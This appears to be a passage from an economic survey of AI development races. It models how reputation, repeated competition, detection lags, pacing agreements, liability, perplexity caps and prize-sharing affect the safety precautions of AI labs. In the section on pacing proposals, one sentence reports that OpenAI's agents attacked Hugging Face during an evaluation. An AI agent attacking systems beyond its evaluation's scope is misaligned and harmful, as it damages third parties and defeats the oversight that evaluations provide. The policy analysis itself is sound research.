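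Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how high the price must be. If a good product costs $c(q)$ to make and the worst that a company can sell costs $c(q_0)$, the lowest price that keeps the company honest is

$$p(q)=c(q)+r\,[c(q)-c(q_0)].$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate over the time customers take to discover the true quality. Suppose a carefully tested product costs $100 to make, an untested one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. If customers find out after a year, a price of $104 is enough. An honest company then earns $4 every year, which is worth $44 today if the first payment comes immediately. A cheat also makes $44, by selling one $60 product for $104.

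If customers take five years to find out, the price must be $124. Shapiro also considers faults that customers may never notice, such as those in safety features. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery each year, the price must be $140, and with a one-in-a-hundred chance it must be $500. Reputation is therefore weak protection against rare disasters, because a developer could skip the relevant tests for years before anyone had reason to suspect it.

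A minimum standard helps by reducing what a company can save by cheating. If the law required enough testing to raise the cost of the worst product from $60 to $80, the extra $400 in the last case would fall to $200. In the published version of this work, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the premium also repays companies for the cost of building a reputation. New companies haven't yet built one, so this restraint should also be weakest for them.

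Customers could discourage corner-cutting much sooner if they could judge safety before buying. Suppose a developer's revenue rises in proportion to $S(T)$, because customers pay more for a safer system. Testing then both increases the reward and makes the developer more likely to keep it, so the hurdle for a decaying reward halves from 6.3 to 3.2 percent. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that not every customer has to be an expert, since a company may maintain quality to keep the few who can recognise it, or because any customer might spot a flaw on a particular visit.

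Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can make such judgments. Airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and buyers of a complex AI model have a similar problem. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that would be too late if a failure were catastrophic. They may also care little about harm to other people, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a biased program.

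Competition can increase spending on safety when accidents hurt the companies that use a model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use the same provider's model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take business from the others. In Tsoy's model, competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

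The company that provides the model may still invest too little in safety, because it doesn't suffer the reputational damage and the fees it negotiates with the agencies give it only part of the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety work costs money but doesn't delay a release. The result therefore applies best to frequent, visible mistakes that a company can correct by paying for more training data, while the testing hurdle matters more for dangers that take time to find.

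## Can continuing competition sustain restraint?

A developer with valuable future business is more careful because a disaster would destroy that business. A continuing contest can also restrain developers because a rival can respond to corner-cutting by cutting corners later.

Suppose two developers each release a system every quarter. If both test fully, each earns $10 million a quarter, and if both rush, each earns $6 million. If only one rushes, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $3 million. If they compete for only one quarter, both rush, because rushing earns more whatever the other does.

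Suppose the contest has no known end. Each developer plans to test in full until the other rushes, then to rush in every later quarter, a plan economists call a grim trigger. A developer that rushes first gains $4 million that quarter and loses $4 million in every later quarter. Each developer therefore keeps testing as long as it values a dollar of profit next quarter at least half as much as a dollar this quarter.

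The plan fails if everyone knows which quarter is the last. Neither developer can later punish the other for rushing in that quarter, so both rush. In the quarter before it, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both rush then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Even without a last quarter, restraint is possible but not certain, because if each developer expects the other to rush forever, neither gains by being careful alone.

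### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh, in the September 2026 version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a continuing contest with a shared danger. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and they can change it at any time. A firm with capability $A$, whose rival has capability $B$, earns profit at the rate

$$\exp(\alpha A-\beta B),\qquad \alpha>\beta>0.$$

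Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate $\beta$. There is no final prize, so a lead brings extra profit only while it lasts.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety measures can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at some hazard rate. This rate can rise with the firm's distance above the threshold, but a constant rate, $\lambda$, makes the arithmetic simpler.

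Two firms that start level on the threshold can race forever or pace, which means developing at speed $g$ so that they never run ahead of safety. With an interest rate of $r$, the value of each course, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is

$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

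$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the profit growth they both give up by slowing down.

For illustration, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4. A year of racing raises a firm's profit by 65 percent if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival lowers it by a third. If both race, profits grow by about 11 percent a year. Suppose also that safety improves half as fast as the firms can develop, and that the interest rate is 15 percent. Pacing is then worth ten years of current profit, which is more than racing is worth if the hazard rate is above 5 percent a year.

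| Hazard rate per year | Value of racing together, in years of current profit | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 2.9 | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 2 percent, no agreement to pace would hold. A firm that races faces the same risk whether or not its rival races, and it earns more if the rival is slower. Each firm can therefore secure at least 14.3 years of profit by racing, which is more than the ten it would get under the agreement.

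Between 5 and 25 percent, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. A firm that races ahead therefore causes its rival to race too. But if each firm expects the other to race forever, slowing down alone from a level start achieves nothing, because the rival's system keeps the danger just as high. At 15 percent, the firms may still race even though they would be twice as well off pacing.

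The upper limit of 25 percent is $(1-g)\alpha$. Above that limit, a leader whose system is exactly at the safety threshold would slow down even if its rival kept racing, because the danger it avoids outweighs the profit growth it gives up while the rival catches up.

In this model, rapidly eroding rewards can make joint restraint more attractive. If $\beta$ rises from 0.4 to 0.48, a rival's progress cancels nearly all of what a firm gains from its own, and pacing beats racing at any hazard rate above 1 percent, because the firms give up little by slowing down together. But the range in which firms would prefer to pace but might race out of mistrust also widens, since its upper limit stays at 25 percent.

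It also matters when they start. At a hazard rate of 15 percent, two level firms that have already run ahead of safety will pause to let it catch up only if their lead over it is less than about 2.3 years of racing. Beyond that point, safety would take more than 4.6 years to catch up, with the danger present throughout, and the firms prefer to keep racing. At a hazard rate of 6 percent, the limit is only about five months of racing.

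Safety research can make pacing easier or harder to sustain. If it speeds up the threshold, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the minimum hazard rate at which pacing is possible falls from 5 to 2 percent. But if it only lowers the hazard rate of running ahead from 6 to 4 percent, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that were running no risk would then race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Stafford and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model of states that can wait to master a technology.

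### When firms respond to past conduct

The three regions assume that firms respond only to the current positions. When firms can also respond to past conduct, a low hazard rate alone does not prove that they must race. Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a level start if the hazard rate is below the lower limit and, in addition,

$$r+\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

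In the example, the right side is 4.1, so the interest rate would have to be about 400 percent a year. At ordinary interest rates, the theorem does not rule out other outcomes.

Some of those outcomes are unsafe. In the middle region, if $r+\lambda<\alpha$, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that gives both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns developing at risk, and each firm's profit grows so quickly during its own turn that it is willing to wait through the other's. The example satisfies $r+\lambda<\alpha$ at a hazard rate of 15 percent. Firms that cooperate to maximise profit may therefore choose a more dangerous course than pacing.

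A grim trigger can sustain pacing under more general assumptions about profit, including different profits for each firm, as long as the hazard rate never exceeds the upper limit. Each firm must prefer pacing to racing at every level of capability the firms will reach, so one firm that prefers racing is enough to prevent pacing. Disagreement about the danger could presumably prevent it too. If the hazard rate in the example is 6 percent but one firm believes it is 4 percent, that firm expects racing to be worth 11.1 years of profit and will not pace.

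### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, rivals cannot see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

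In the example, pacing survives at a hazard rate of 5.5 percent only if the lag is no longer than three months. The limit rises to about six months at 6 percent and five years at 15 percent. Above 25 percent, pacing can survive any lag, though racing together also remains possible.

Knowing a rival's capability helps when competition continues, unlike in the precipice model, where teams choose their precautions only once. Firms that choose repeatedly can use that knowledge to check whether a rival is keeping its word.

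### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the August version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and model two firms in that position.

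In this model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart after that. Development creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. Until then, the more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard rate for both.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they do not race forever, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the gain from getting ahead. They advance their technology at least as far as a firm whose rival never started, and no further than a firm that always expects its rival's technology to stay at its current level. At that upper limit, even a firm with this optimistic expectation would rather stop, and each firm also knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

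One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these limits can be. Progress raises the value of a firm's product at a rate of 0.3 a year, and moving ahead of a level rival wins customers worth another 0.5. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The upper limit is about 3.5 years, when the hazard rate reaches 0.8, and the lower limit is 1.9 years. If progress won no customers from the rival, both firms would stop after one year. The chance of a disaster by then is 22 percent, compared with 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper one, so even when firms are certain to stop eventually, a disaster can be likely to happen first.

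The upper limit no longer holds if news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stops first watches its rival pull ahead, and it remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices. With profits of the form $\exp(\alpha A-\beta B)$ and a constant hazard rate above $\alpha$, racing forever is an equilibrium if the rate at which firms detect a stop is below

$$\bar\omega=\frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

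Fudenberg and Koh set $r$ at 0.1, $\lambda$ at 1, $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.25. The critical rate is then one-fifteenth per year, or an average lag of fifteen years. A lag of a few months would not by itself keep these firms racing forever. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they may overshoot the upper limit, but with fast detection the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the lag.

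Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops racing. The firms can end the race either by stopping together on an agreed date or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows. Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first. But it also makes it less risky to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

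With the same numbers, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8.3 percent chance (odds of 9 to 100) that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection lag is longer than about 28 months, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If the lag is between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it is below 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, while a large one would help.

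This trap exists only if each firm's confidence in the other is between about 7 and 12 percent. If confidence is below about 5 percent, the firms race no matter how fast detection is. These figures are low because the danger in this example is so high that racing firms expect a disaster within about a year. If the danger were milder, a firm would need more confidence in its rival before stopping first.

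Continuing competition does much less to sustain restraint if stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again if it finds that its rival hasn't slowed. A firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart, so it has no way to respond if its rival continues. Fudenberg and Koh leave to future work a version in which firms can restart. A laboratory that disbanded its research teams would be closer to the irreversible case than one that delayed its next training run.

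### Waiting to learn from a rival

A firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI system in the first of two periods or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half of the market if its rival deploys later.

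Suppose a safe system earns $100 million a period for a firm that has the market to itself. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and deploying an unsafe system alone costs the firm $450 million. A firm that deploys alone for one period then loses $10 million on average. If both firms deploy and share the market, each loses $5 million on average. Suppose also that private tests are perfect, that second-period profits count in full, and that both systems are safe with a probability of 72 percent. Deploying early brings no useful information, so both firms would earn more if both waited.

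The result depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps:

| Share kept by the first firm | Gain from being first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $3.6 million | Both wait |
| 60% | $7.2 million | Both wait, or both deploy early |
| 70% | $14.4 million | Both deploy early |

At 60 percent, deploying early is not worth a loss of $10 million if the rival waits, but it is worth a loss of $5 million if the rival deploys. Choi and colleagues call the second case a race driven by the fear of missing out. The temptation to deploy early is greater when the two systems are likely to share flaws, as they may if both use similar methods. This is because a firm with a safe system then more often faces a rival with a safe one.

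When tests are poor, shared flaws can instead make each firm wait for the other to deploy first. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, private tests catch only half of the unsafe ones, and the first firm to deploy keeps 55 percent of the market. If only one firm deploys early, it expects $34 million over the two periods. The other learns from its rival's experience whether its own system is safe, and expects $36 million. Each would rather be second, but if neither deploys early, each expects less than $20 million.

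A firm may hold back so that its rival takes the risk of deploying early. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry when there is less early deployment than would maximise the firms' joint profit. But if a disaster would do great harm outside the firms, society is usually better off when neither deploys early. Waiting for a rival is still a weak form of restraint, since somebody has to go first.

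In this model, firms rush because an early lead lasts. If the first firm kept only half of the market once a rival arrived, the gain from being first would vanish. A reward that decayed completely between periods would therefore favour waiting. This is the opposite of the testing hurdle's prediction, because the rival enters only after the tests are over and the waiting firm loses no profitable sales.

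Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability would make a lone firm's incentives match society's interests. The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefits. If it earns a third of what a safe system is worth and customers get the rest, it should pay for a third of the harm from any disaster. Two competing firms might still rush under this rule, so they suggest that direct regulation based on risk assessments may be necessary too.

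### The proposals to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down without stopping, taking enough time to make their systems safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. He argued for acting then because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match that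 commitment.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten the lag before rivals learn of hidden progress. In the example with a hazard rate of 6 percent, a shorter lag could decide whether pacing survives. But evaluators shorten the lag only if they tell rivals how capable the internal systems are. Amodei mainly wants them to check safety practices, report incidents and assess whether systems behave as intended. They could do all of that without revealing that a company had sped up.

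The leader also gives up less in Amodei's plan than under the model's pacing strategy, in which a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A follower might reasonably ask why it should agree to a pace that keeps it behind.

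Another obstacle is that competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked for a waiver, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The models partly support this suspicion. Firms agree to pace when doing so raises their profits, and the equilibrium in which they take turns shows that what is best for them need not be safest. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include customers, so it cannot show whether customers would gain from the agreement.

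By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He also said that competition can encourage care, because companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. None of the models includes competition for staff, and the evidence for this effect is his own experience.

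### What would developers measure?

To pace, rivals need to know how capable each other's systems are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and researchers often report its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

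Developers would adopt common limits based partly on this measure and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. This resembles the safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, except that a company at a limit could move people into safety research to get past it sooner.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. He argued that if developers limited loss alone, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

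The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) uses Kaplan's figures to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in scores comes from later training. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its systems kept getting more capable, much as a firm in the innovation-race model could race unseen.

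Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap might be. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as it has at the frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be nearly slow enough in the example, where safety improves at half the speed of racing, but not if safety improved at a third of that speed. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply under a cap, when developers would have to look for improvements elsewhere.

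Comparison is also difficult because each company calculates loss on its own private code. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to The Rupture Brief, however, their essay named no outside body to verify limits. Kaplan's reply mentioned evaluators working inside the companies. These evaluators could check that a company had calculated its loss correctly, but they would need a common test to tell whether two companies were keeping the same pace.

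## What if rewards decay now but a decisive prize may come later?

AI developers may be in both kinds of contest at once. They sell models that rivals overtake within months, and some also expect one future system to decide the competition. A developer in both contests has to weigh the profits from its current product against its chances of building that system first.

### Rounds of profit and a final prize

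*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts both rewards into one model. Two developers work through $W$ rounds. In each round they share a market benefit $b$ in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete the last round wins a final prize $B$, which they split if they tie. A careful developer pays a safety cost $c$ each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed $s > 1$, so it finishes in $W/s$ rounds, but with probability $p$ a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

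Developers in this model copy whichever strategy earns more per round. In a large population, careful play is the likelier to take over if it earns more against an even mix of careful and unsafe rivals. When the finish is near, the final prize dwarfs everything else. A careful developer then averages $B/2W$ per round against a careful rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages $(1-p)sB/W$ against a careful rival and half of that against an unsafe one. So careful play spreads when

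$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p)\,\frac{3sB}{2W},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster ($s = 1.5$), developers take precautions only when the risk is above 78 percent. But they would all earn more by being careful at any risk above $1-1/s$, or 33 percent, so between those two figures they lose out by racing.

Some developers may instead start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds if $b$ is 4, $c$ is 1, $s$ is 1.5, $B$ is 10,000 and nobody detects unsafe work.

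| Rounds to the final prize | Risk above which developers earn more if all are careful | Risk above which matching a rival's care spreads | Risk above which unconditional care spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 64% |

Matching does little to deter unsafe play in a short race, because one careful round is enough to lose the final prize to an unsafe rival. In a long race, matching deprives the unsafe rival of many rounds of extra profit. The restraint found in continuing competition therefore mostly survives when the prize is distant but disappears when it is near. The table compares races of different lengths, though, and each developer picks one strategy for the whole race, so the model does not show how developers' behavior changes as the finish approaches.

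In the bottom row, when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent, developers can end up careful even though they would earn more if they were all reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that society may need to encourage risk-taking there. But they measure social welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so the advice doesn't apply to disasters that hurt other people.

They also test a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster destroys its careful rival's earnings too. The short-race thresholds stay the same, since a careful developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In the longest race, the threshold for matching doubles from 25 to 50 percent, because care no longer protects a developer from its rival's disaster. Careful play is also harder to sustain with more rivals. With five developers and a near finish, it spreads only when the risk is above 94 percent. *Artificial Intelligence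 Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds less unsafe play, at both time scales, when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

### Adding up small risks

In Han and colleagues' model, $p$ is the risk over the whole race, so a million unsafe rounds are no more dangerous than a hundred. To compare the total danger of a single prize with that of decaying rewards, a model needs a risk for each product generation.

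The precipice model can supply one. When neither of two teams knows anyone's capability and $\mu=1$, the chance of disaster in a race is $1-1/(2e)$, where $e$ is the prize gap. A single race in which the loser gets nothing ($e=1$) carries a 50 percent risk. If rewards decay, the gap in each race should be smaller. At $e=0.55$ the risk is 9.1 percent per race, and seven such races in a row carry a combined risk of

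$$1-(1-0.091)^7\approx 49\%.$$

An eighth race takes it to 53 percent. At four releases a year, seven generations last less than two years.

At $e=0.5$ the risk is zero, however many generations follow. At 0.52 the risk takes eighteen generations to pass 50 percent, and at 0.6 it takes four. The comparison between one big race and many small ones therefore depends on small differences in the prize gap.

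As before, the risk is no longer zero if capabilities are public. Each race at $e=0.55$ then has a 45 percent risk, and two such races have a combined risk of 70 percent, more than the 67 percent from one race at $e=1$.

This arithmetic uses the same risk for every generation, but developers might learn from small failures. If they learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, starting from 9.1 percent, the total risk over seven generations would be 17 percent and would hardly rise after that. But each generation is also more capable, which could increase the risk. If the risk instead grew by a quarter each time, the total would be 79 percent.

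Repetition also changes the teams' incentives, because a disaster now would prevent all the later races. Let $C$ be what each team expects to earn from them. If the current system works, the winner gets $1+C$ and the loser $1-e+C$, so the prize gap, as a share of what the winner gets, shrinks to

$$\frac{e}{1+C}.$$

At $e=0.55$, a future worth a tenth of the current prize is enough to reduce the gap to 0.5, where both teams take full precautions. If everyone knows that only seven races remain, only the last one is dangerous in this case, and the total risk is 9.1 percent instead of 49 percent.

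The same calculation produces a sprint if the loser of each race gets nothing. With $e=1$, the first three of the seven races are safe, and the risks in the last four are 14, 27, 38 and 50 percent, because the teams have fewer future races to protect. If there is no last race, both teams take full precautions every time, as long as they value the next race at 70 percent or more of the current one. This is nearly the opposite of the prediction that decaying rewards lead to steady corner-cutting.

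All of it assumes that the teams start each race level and that a disaster would end the series for both.

### Could AI-assisted research make leads last?

Future races make developers careful only if losing the current race doesn't ruin their chances in later ones. Suppose two teams run one ordinary race at $e=0.55$ and then compete for a decisive prize worth ten times as much. For simplicity, assume the decisive race involves no danger. If the ordinary race doesn't affect the decisive one, each team expects 5 from the decisive race. The winner of the ordinary race then expects 6 in total and the loser 5.45, so both take full precautions.

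If the winner of the ordinary race goes on to win the decisive prize nine times out of ten, it expects 10 in all and the loser expects 1.45. The gap is now 0.855, and the chance of disaster in the ordinary race rises to 42 percent. The early winner's advantage has no effect unless its chance of taking the decisive prize exceeds about two in three. So a routine product release can become as dangerous as a decisive race if leads compound.

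AI-assisted research is the most obvious way for that to happen, since the developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying this inside Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's main estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

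These estimates are uncertain, with the speed-up ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its stated reason was that the evidence could accelerate other developers, which suggests that Anthropic thinks some of its advantage would spread if rivals knew more.

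A leader that speeds up does not necessarily lengthen its lead. Suppose a developer is ahead by what used to be a year's progress. If everyone now moves twice as fast, the lead shrinks to six months, because that is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. If only the leader doubles its speed, the lead grows to two years of progress at the old pace after one year, and to three after two. Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on how much better the leader's private tools are than those its rivals can build or buy.

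METR's figures do not settle this. The estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, which might suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from the others. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two other explanations that METR offers. METR's earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

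The measured decay of leads points the other way. Using data that run into October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the capability advantage from a new release halves in about 12 to 17 months. But they could observe only released models, and a lead could be growing where customers cannot see it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some experts expected automated research to cause a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

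### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a period in which advances in AI do speed up further AI research. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its models more capable and another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety.

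A catastrophe caused by any of the three labs destroys them all. If none happens, every lab keeps a business, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as a business. Arriving early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins it 55 percent of the time.

A one-month delay reduces a lab's expected earnings by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent lost because the money comes later and 2.5 percent because rivals become more likely to win the prize. But a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together. In equilibrium, each lab therefore takes an extra month only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that slowed all three equally would not change their chances of winning, so an extra month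 would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.25 points.

Gan compares racing with a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, and with two halfway cases:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts its rivals' losses as its own | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
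| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first, while labs still ignore their rivals' losses, cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it once labs count those losses cuts the risk from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The share averages 65 percent over the two orders. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the losses it might cause responds three times as strongly to the prize.

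Most of the important inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the three labs and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, then set the size of the advantage from arriving early so that racing labs would devote exactly half their computing power to research. The model therefore calculates how strong the incentive from the prize must be for labs to race this fast, and does not predict that they will.

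The result depends most on the danger at full speed. If that danger is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. Below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would make labs race at least this fast even without a prize. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so a figure as high as 75 percent has to be based on what much more capable systems would do.

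The model cannot produce a final sprint because each lab's research share stays constant. Still, three quarters of the hazard in the racing case falls in the last three of the eighteen months. This timing is also an assumption, based on the idea that more capable systems are more dangerous, but it shows that danger can surge near the end without any change in how careful the labs are.

### The White House accord

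On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no limit on speed.

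In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from arriving early. It could reduce the danger if audits led to more safety work. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

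This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the accord affects only safety spending. An auditor's findings could also slow a lab down by persuading its board to delay a system, but the model has no such mechanism. Even if it did, one lab's restraint would achieve much less than a rule for all labs. If a single lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent.

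### Sharing the prize or testing by common rules

One remedy is to make winning less valuable. If the labs in Gan's model agreed to share half of the prize equally, the contested part would fall from half to a quarter of the industry's value, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. A common rule that delayed every lab by at most a year would reduce the chance to 47 percent. Sharing the whole prize would still leave a 12 percent risk, because each lab would still ignore its rivals' losses.

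The Windfall Clause, under which firms promise to donate much of any enormous profit, works the same way. Firms might sign it out of self-interest. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should take effect only once every competitor has signed, and they find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With two firms, $e=\mu=1$ and public capabilities, a firm that doesn't yet know its position can expect only a sixth of the prize, after allowing for the chance of a disaster or of losing the race, so it would agree to donate the entire prize if it valued a donated dollar at more than 17 cents.

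A firm that later found itself in the lead might still want a clause. Suppose it faces a 50 percent risk of disaster because a rival is close behind, and it values a donated dollar at 60 cents. A clause committing it to donate 62.5 percent of the prize is just enough to make full precautions worthwhile. The share it keeps and the share it donates are then together worth 75 percent of the prize to it, with no risk of disaster, compared with an expected 50 percent without the clause.

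But the clause applies only to extremely large profits. It would shrink a decisive prize but not the ordinary rents from each product generation, so a developer would have just as much reason to cut a few weeks of tests to get this quarter's model out. If leads compound, the clause could still help earlier in the contest by making it less important to enter the last race with a lead.

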